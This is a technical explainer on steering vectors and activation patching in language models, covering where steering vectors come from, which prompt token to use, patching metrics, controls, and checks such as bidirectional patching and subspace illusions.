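In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) always added the vector in the same way, during generation, and changed only its source. They used prompts that requested a behaviour, the same prompts followed by an answer that showed it, or the answer alone. From each text they took either the last token's state or the average state over all tokens. The tasks included mentioning a concept, adopting a style, refusing requests and giving nonsensical but readable answers.

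| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The numbers are success rates averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. Each rate comes from the best combination of layers and strength, so it overstates what a user could expect from settings chosen in advance. The final prompt token still outperformed the answer average when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

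Their explanation is that a useful vector comes from a state in which the model is about to show the behaviour. A state after the behaviour has appeared may record what the text contains without causing the model to produce more of it. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. Vectors from the token just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over a text that included the answer. But this comparison changed both the text and how the states were read, so averaging may explain part of the gap.

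Ye and colleagues improved the vectors further by using a baseline for each prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for sentences about dogs and ends with an unfinished answer, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last state reflects the request for dogs, but also the topic of stress and the grammar of the sentence. They therefore subtracted the last state produced by the same unfinished answer without the request. In Gemma 2 9B, averages of these differences succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 60% for an ordinary contrast between positive and negative examples.

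### Which token at the end of the prompt?

A chat prompt usually ends with several formatting tokens, which aren't interchangeable as sources. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compared four of them in Llama 3.1 8B: the marker that opens the speaker's label, the label "assistant", the marker that closes it, and a line break.

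They extracted vectors for 512 concepts by placing an instruction, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage, before half of their prompts. For each block, they chose the source token that attended most to the instruction. To steer the model, they added the vector to every token. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which steering worked.

| Source token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
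|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

The closing marker gave almost perfect results for moods but failed for most fears. A researcher who used only that token could wrongly conclude that the model has no usable direction for fear of marriage.

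Davarmanesh and colleagues report a rise from 49.3% to 78.2% because they compare against the closing marker, which earlier work used. The opening marker, the best fixed token overall, already reaches 61.3%. Using the best fixed token for each type of concept would average 73.5%, so choosing a separate token for each block matters mainly for the experts.

The full method reportedly steers about 95% of the concepts, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. Token choice alone doesn't account for this result, because the method also selects which blocks to edit and learns from the amount of attention to the instruction in each example, instead of treating all examples with an instruction alike.

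The last token of these prompts is a line break, which was a poor source of vectors for everything except moods. This may partly explain why vectors from the final prompt token worked less well in Llama than in the other two models Ye and colleagues tested.

### Why the first word is a poor test for a long answer

Patching experiments usually measure how an edit affects one next token. This works for a question whose answer is "Rome" or "Paris", but a poem and a paragraph about the same subject can both begin with "The", so an edit that makes the model write verse might hardly change the probability of the first token. Edits that start at the first generated token can't change that token's probability at all, so this measurement would show no effect even if they changed the rest of the text.

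One alternative is to score a whole answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the score is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Gao and colleagues used this kind of sum when they trained vectors to produce a particular answer. An edit that raises the log-probability of each token by 0.05 barely affects the first token, but over 200 tokens the increases add up to 10, which makes the whole answer about 22,000 times as likely.

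The sum also has a weakness, because computing it means giving the model the earlier words of the desired answer at every step. A model given half a poem is likely to continue in verse with or without an edit. If the steered model would never have begun the poem, a high score for the later lines is poor evidence of what it will write. Letting the model generate its own answer avoids this problem.

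A first-word test can also make an edit look better than it is. In the experiments on models that write out their reasoning, swapping a state often changed the next answer the model mentioned but almost never its final answer. Other edits can affect text written much later. In Zhu and Zhu's maths problems, editing the final prompt token influenced the format of the last line, after the model had written out its reasoning. Over a shorter distance, the edit at a line break changed the rhyme at the end of a poem's next line.

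Damage can also take time to appear. Gao and colleagues stopped each answer after 32 tokens, while Zhu and Zhu allowed up to 512 for most behaviours and 4,096 for maths. A steering strength that leaves the first 32 tokens readable may still cause repetition or nonsense later, especially if the vector is added at every token.

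## How should a layer and position be chosen and checked?

A researcher chooses where to make an edit by trying each combination of layer and token position on one set of prompts, then running tests that could show the best combination to be the wrong choice. Automatic methods can narrow the search for a steering vector, but the chosen combination still needs those tests.

| Step | Error it guards against |
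|---|---|
| 1. Build pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, line up token by token and get correct answers from the model | Tracing a difference that is irrelevant to the question |
| 2. Run patches whose results are known in advance | Bugs, and layers or positions that are off by one |
| 3. Sweep whole states over layers and positions, recording logit differences and flips | Missing partial effects, or mistaking a threshold for a sudden change |
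| 4. Exchange the base and source prompts and repeat | Mistaking one necessary part for everything the answer needs |
| 5. Cut off the final token's later attention | Placing the crossover too early |
| 6. Add a random vector of equal size | Counting damage as control |
| 7. Test the chosen cell on new prompts | Picking a cell that did well by luck |
| 8. Reword the prompts | Mistaking a quirk of one template for a general result |

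### Choosing what the prompts differ in

Patching can only show the effect of something that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can show where the model handles the politician's identity, but not where it determines that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one.

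One sentence can be used for several different experiments. In the indirect-object task, the model reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". The table shows three ways to change the names.

| Names in the other prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The name of the correct answer and its position in the sentence |
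| Mary and John … Mary | The name of the correct answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether the sentence repeats a name at all |

The choice of layer and position affects which components seem important. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the repeated name in GPT-2 small's prompt, they missed most of the three attention heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every method they tried found all three heads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring and a wide range of changes for confirming a result.

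The model should also answer both prompts correctly, because otherwise a failed flip may only mean that it couldn't answer the source prompt. This filter limits the conclusion to questions the model can answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether goals such as "cook a warm dinner for the family" were short-term or long-term, and kept 160 of 200 pairs. In 15 of the 40 discarded pairs, the model labeled a clearly long-term goal short-term, so the experiment can't explain those errors.

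Pairs with almost the same logit difference in both runs also need to be excluded. The recovery formula divides by the gap between those two values, so when the gap is tiny, a negligible change can produce a very large recovery score.

### Swapped words or noise?

Zhang and Nanda made the base run in two ways. They either added random noise to the key tokens' embeddings or swapped those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". They then restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. The middle-layer peak that Meng and colleagues found with noise therefore depends partly on their method.

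An experiment on the indirect-object task suggests why. In normal runs, the heads that copy the name gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed. Noise split the attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), so it disrupted how the heads work as well as removing information. Restoring the signals that normally guide these heads brought back the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

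On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise, so noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak. Zhang and Nanda still recommend swapping words wherever suitable words with the same number of tokens exist, because both prompts are then ordinary text.

Their experiments covered models with up to 6 billion parameters. The trigger study by Kulumba and colleagues provides a partial check on a larger model. There, too, noise and ordinary words gave different results for where the transfer starts, but the same result for where it is complete.

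### Aligning prompts of unequal length

Some changes to a prompt add or remove tokens. In one of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B chooses between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years. One prompt includes an instruction to choose what is best over the next 8 months, and the model takes the smaller, earlier payment. Without that instruction, it takes the larger one. The prompts have 166 and 142 tokens, so most positions after the extra sentence don't match.

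The researchers align such prompts in three steps.

1. Find markers that occur in both prompts, such as the headings "SITUATION" and "TASK", the option labels and the amounts of money.
2. Pair each marker's position in one prompt with its position in the other, and pair the beginnings and ends as well.
3. Map the positions between two markers in proportion. If the markers are at $a$ and $b$ in one prompt and at $a'$ and $b'$ in the other, then position $p$ corresponds to

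$$p' = a' + \frac{p-a}{b-a}\,(b'-a').$$

For example, if a passage runs from position 40 to 50 in one prompt and from 40 to 45 in the other, position 44 in the first maps to position 42 in the second.

Proportional mapping matches tokens by their relative position in the passage, so matched tokens may differ in meaning. The 24 tokens of the extra sentence have no counterpart, but the mapping still assigns them to the later section headed "ACTION". A patch there supplies the deadline but also overwrites part of the instructions, and either change could affect the answer. Inserting an irrelevant sentence with the same number of tokens where the sentence is missing would avoid this problem.

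For whole-state patches, the researchers use the token just before the option label, which predicts the choice. It has the same role in both prompts, so it needs no proportional mapping. The model's answer begins with "I choose:", so the last token of the user's prompt only predicts "I". Patching every position would reproduce the source answer at any layer and give no information about depth.

In this pair, patching the state that enters each layer gives a recovery of about 0.1 at layer 20 and about 1 at layer 24. A summary elsewhere in the same study, however, gives about 0.5 at layer 19, so anyone reusing the result should repeat the sweep. Patching the state that leaves each layer gives a recovery that briefly reaches 1.4, meaning the patched model favours the early payment more than the source run does.

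### Sweeping the grid and measuring the effect

The sweep should start by patching the whole state at one layer at a time, and test single attention steps, MLPs or heads only where patching the whole state has an effect. Patching several MLP layers together can make a weak peak look strong. In GPT-2 XL, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. The layers may work together, or the joint patch may stop corrupted information from passing between them. Either way, the effect can't be attributed to a single layer in the window.

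The choice of metric can change which token looks best. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of MLP patches over all layers, then divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

| Base run | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token is clearly ahead when the effect is measured by probability, but when it is measured by logit difference, the lead is small after a swap and disappears after noise. Probability exaggerates changes near a threshold because the same shift in a logit changes the probability more there.

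Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can also miss components that make that answer less likely. After a name swap, the original name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. For this reason, the probability metric missed one head that hurts performance, but the logit difference detected it.

The logit difference can also mislead, because an edit that damages the model can raise it. Suppose the difference is −4 in the base run and +6 in the source run. An edit that destroys the model's knowledge of both answers might leave their logits equal, making the difference 0. That is a recovery of 0.4, even though the edit transferred nothing. The researcher should therefore record both logits separately and check the model's text output.

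Separate scores can also show a difference that the logit difference hides. In the test on short-term and long-term goals, the recoveries for patches in the two directions differed by at most 0.06 at layer 24. But the patch toward "short" produced 47% of the full reduction in the wrong answer's log-probability, compared with 23% for the patch toward "long".

If a model rarely answers correctly, flips and logit differences may both be unusable. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied a 781-million-parameter model that passed their knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so they measured KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. KL divergence measures how much a patch changed the output, but not whether the change favoured a particular answer.

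Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several metrics, since this takes little extra compute, and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ. For choosing a layer and position, this means using the logit difference to find candidates and then checking whether an edit there is strong enough to flip the model's answer.

### Patching in both directions

Patching a state from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for the answer. The two tests give different results when two components contribute to the same answer.

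| How the components combine | Restoring one when both are corrupted | Corrupting one when both are intact |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | No effect | The answer fails |
| Either one is enough | The answer returns | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination. If "Peace" is still corrupted, restoring only the head's output does nothing, but restoring the neuron's output is enough because it already reflects both words. A sweep that only restores activations would therefore find the neuron and miss the head.

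The investment choices show the same asymmetry in a real model. At layers 21 and 22, corrupting the state before the choice disrupted the answer much more than restoring that state recovered it. From layer 24 on, both effects were strong. An edit meant to install a new choice should therefore be made at layer 24 or later, even though an edit at layer 22 can disrupt the old one.

Exchanging the prompts also gives an exact check on the code. If the prompts have equal length, overwriting the final token's state at a given layer in run A with its state from run B produces the same set of states as overwriting all the other tokens' states at that layer in run B with those from run A. Everything after that layer must then be identical, so the two recoveries must add up to 1 at every layer. If they don't, the code is editing the wrong states.

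### Controls with a known result

Copying a run's own states back into it should change nothing. If the output changes, the program may be reading a state from one layer and writing it to another. This test won't catch an error that shifts reading and writing by the same amount, but the final-token curve will, because its recovery must be 1 after the last block. Patching a position before the first difference between the prompts should also have no effect.

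These controls test the software. To test whether mixing two runs disrupts the model, a researcher can patch between prompts that differ in content but have the same answer, such as two prompts with different short-term goals. Rios-Sialer and colleagues propose this control for future work. If such a patch changes the answer, part of an ordinary patch's effect may also come from disruption.

A random vector of equal size tests for damage more directly. If the ordinary patch changes the state from $h$ to $h_{\text{source}}$, the control uses a random direction $u$ of length one:

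$$h \leftarrow h + \lVert h_{\text{source}} - h\rVert\, u.$$

For steering, the random vector should have the same length as $\alpha v$. The control needs many random directions, since a single one may be unusually harmful or harmless. It is also fairly easy to pass, because most random vectors overlap very little with the directions the model uses. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.016. A harder test uses the difference between the activations for two unrelated prompts at the same layer and position, rescaled to the length of $\alpha v$.

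### Removing later attention

A successful patch at the final token doesn't show that the token has finished reading the prompt. Restricting later attention, as Yan and Mamidanna and colleagues did for addition, can check a candidate crossover at layer $l$:

1. Run unedited prompts while blocking the final token's attention to the earlier tokens in every block after $l$.
2. Repeat with the blocking extended to block $l$ itself.
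3. Patch the final token after block $l$ and block its later attention in the same run.

If the answers persist in the first test but not in the second, the final token still depends on something that block $l$ supplies. The third test shows whether the patched state can produce the source answer without further input from the prompt.

Failure is harder to interpret than success, because blocking attention can itself give later layers unusual input. Attention to the marker at the start of the prompt should stay unblocked, as it did in the addition experiments. Setting the whole attention output to zero is a harsher test, because it also removes the information the final token gets by attending to its own position.

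### New prompts and new wordings

The best combination of layer and position in a large sweep will usually look better than it is. Suppose a sweep covers 32 layers and 20 positions, and an edit at any of the 640 combinations has a true flip rate of 10%, meaning it flips 10% of answers. With 20 pairs of prompts per combination and independent results, there is about a 78% chance that at least one will have a measured flip rate of 35% or more. Testing that combination on new pairs would bring the estimate back toward 10%. The new prompts should contain different names and facts, and the researcher should fix the layer, position and strength before running them.

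To estimate the uncertainty at each layer, Rios-Sialer and colleagues draw 160 pairs at random from their 160, with repeats allowed, and recompute the average. They do this 10,000 times to see how much the result depends on the particular pairs. They did not correct for testing many layers, so they warn that their smaller effects should be interpreted with caution.

Prompts with new facts may still share the quirks of the old ones if they use the same sentence pattern. All the questions about goals used one template, and 46% of the pairs contrasted an everyday goal with one about a career or mastery. Words such as "top" and "professional" were more common in the long-term goals, so the patching results may partly reflect prestige instead of time. Attention in layer 24 was also important for the investment choices, which contain no such words, and this is some evidence against that explanation.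 The researchers suggest a cleaner pair, "fix the bike before lunch" and "fix old bikes over many years".

Paraphrasing a prompt can change a token's index, so the position should be defined by the token's role, such as "last token of the subject". If the best layer also changes between paraphrases, reporting a range of layers is more accurate than reporting a single one.

### How one direction can mislead

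An edit that replaces only part of a state, along a direction found by training, needs a further check. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how such an edit can flip an answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A simple example is a network that receives $x = 1$ or $x = -1$ and should return it unchanged. It stores three numbers, $(x, x, 0)$, and outputs the first plus twice the third. The second number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the third would affect the output if it weren't always zero. The table shows what happens when we edit a run with $x = 1$ using states from a run with $x = -1$.

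| Part overwritten | Stored numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| The first number | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| The second and third numbers | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| Only the direction (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

In the last row, the edit changes the sum of the second and third numbers from 1, its value in the base run, to −1, its value in the source run, and keeps their difference at 1. This makes the third number −1, a value it never has in a normal run. The output flips even though the first number, which normally determines it, hasn't changed. Overwriting both numbers completely doesn't flip the output.

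The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect which of the two names occurs twice, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seems to play little role in the task. When the researchers overwrote all its neurons at the final token with values from a prompt with the opposite name order, the logit difference in favour of the correct name rose by about 0.4. Overwriting a single trained direction instead lowered it by about 1.3.

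About half of that direction, by squared length, varied with the order of the names but could not affect the MLP's output. The other half could affect the output but normally varied much less. Removing the first half made the edit about 3.3 times weaker, as we would expect from the toy network. Training could even find a direction with a strong effect in an MLP with random weights, which can't have learned anything about names.

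Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the term "illusion" in a reply. They argue that good explanations can also meet the original paper's definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how the researchers trained and evaluated the directions. The dispute is about what researchers can infer from a successful edit about the model's normal computation. A dormant pathway may be good enough for someone who only wants to change the output, though it could behave unpredictably on other prompts.

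A practical test is to overwrite the whole component at the same place. If editing one direction flips the answer but overwriting the whole component doesn't, the model probably doesn't normally use that direction to carry the information. It also helps to compare the trained direction with the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt. In the residual stream after layer 8, where a trained direction flipped about 80% of answers, their cosine similarity was about 0.85.

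### When removing a component changes little

The opposite error is to dismiss a component because removing it has little effect on the model's output. Later components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. In the indirect-object task, for example, backup heads begin to copy the right name when the usual heads are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) that self-repair replaces about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.9.

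A small, informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat shows how much the result can depend on the prompt. The model reads a list of fruits, "Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango", then a second list with one fruit missing, and has to supply the missing one. The answer is "Mango" when the second list has Peach, Orange and Grape, and "Orange" when it has Peach, Mango and Grape. Copying the layer 12 attention output from the run on the "Mango" prompt into the run on the "Orange" prompt recovered 79.9% of the logit difference.

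Setting that output to zero left the model with 92.6% of its original preference on the "Mango" prompt but removed the preference almost entirely on the "Orange" prompt. The experimenter treated the "Orange" prompt as the corrupted one and concluded that layer 12 is redundant in normal runs but necessary in corrupted ones.

Both prompts are ordinary questions with correct answers, so there is a simpler explanation than self-repair. In the first list, "Mango" comes right after "Grape and", so the model can answer the "Mango" prompt by copying the list in order. Copying gives the wrong fruit on the "Orange" prompt, where the model has to work out which fruit is missing. Testing a list order for which copying fails on both prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

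A researcher can test for redundancy directly by removing two components together and then restoring one. Peng and colleagues did this in a model that keeps four parallel residual streams. Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 undid about three quarters or more of the damage from removing both, so each could largely replace the other. Streams 1 and 3 also had similar contents, but when both were removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid only 67%.

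Self-repair is less of a problem when the edit replaces a whole state with one from another prompt, because later components then receive a consistent state instead of one with information missing.
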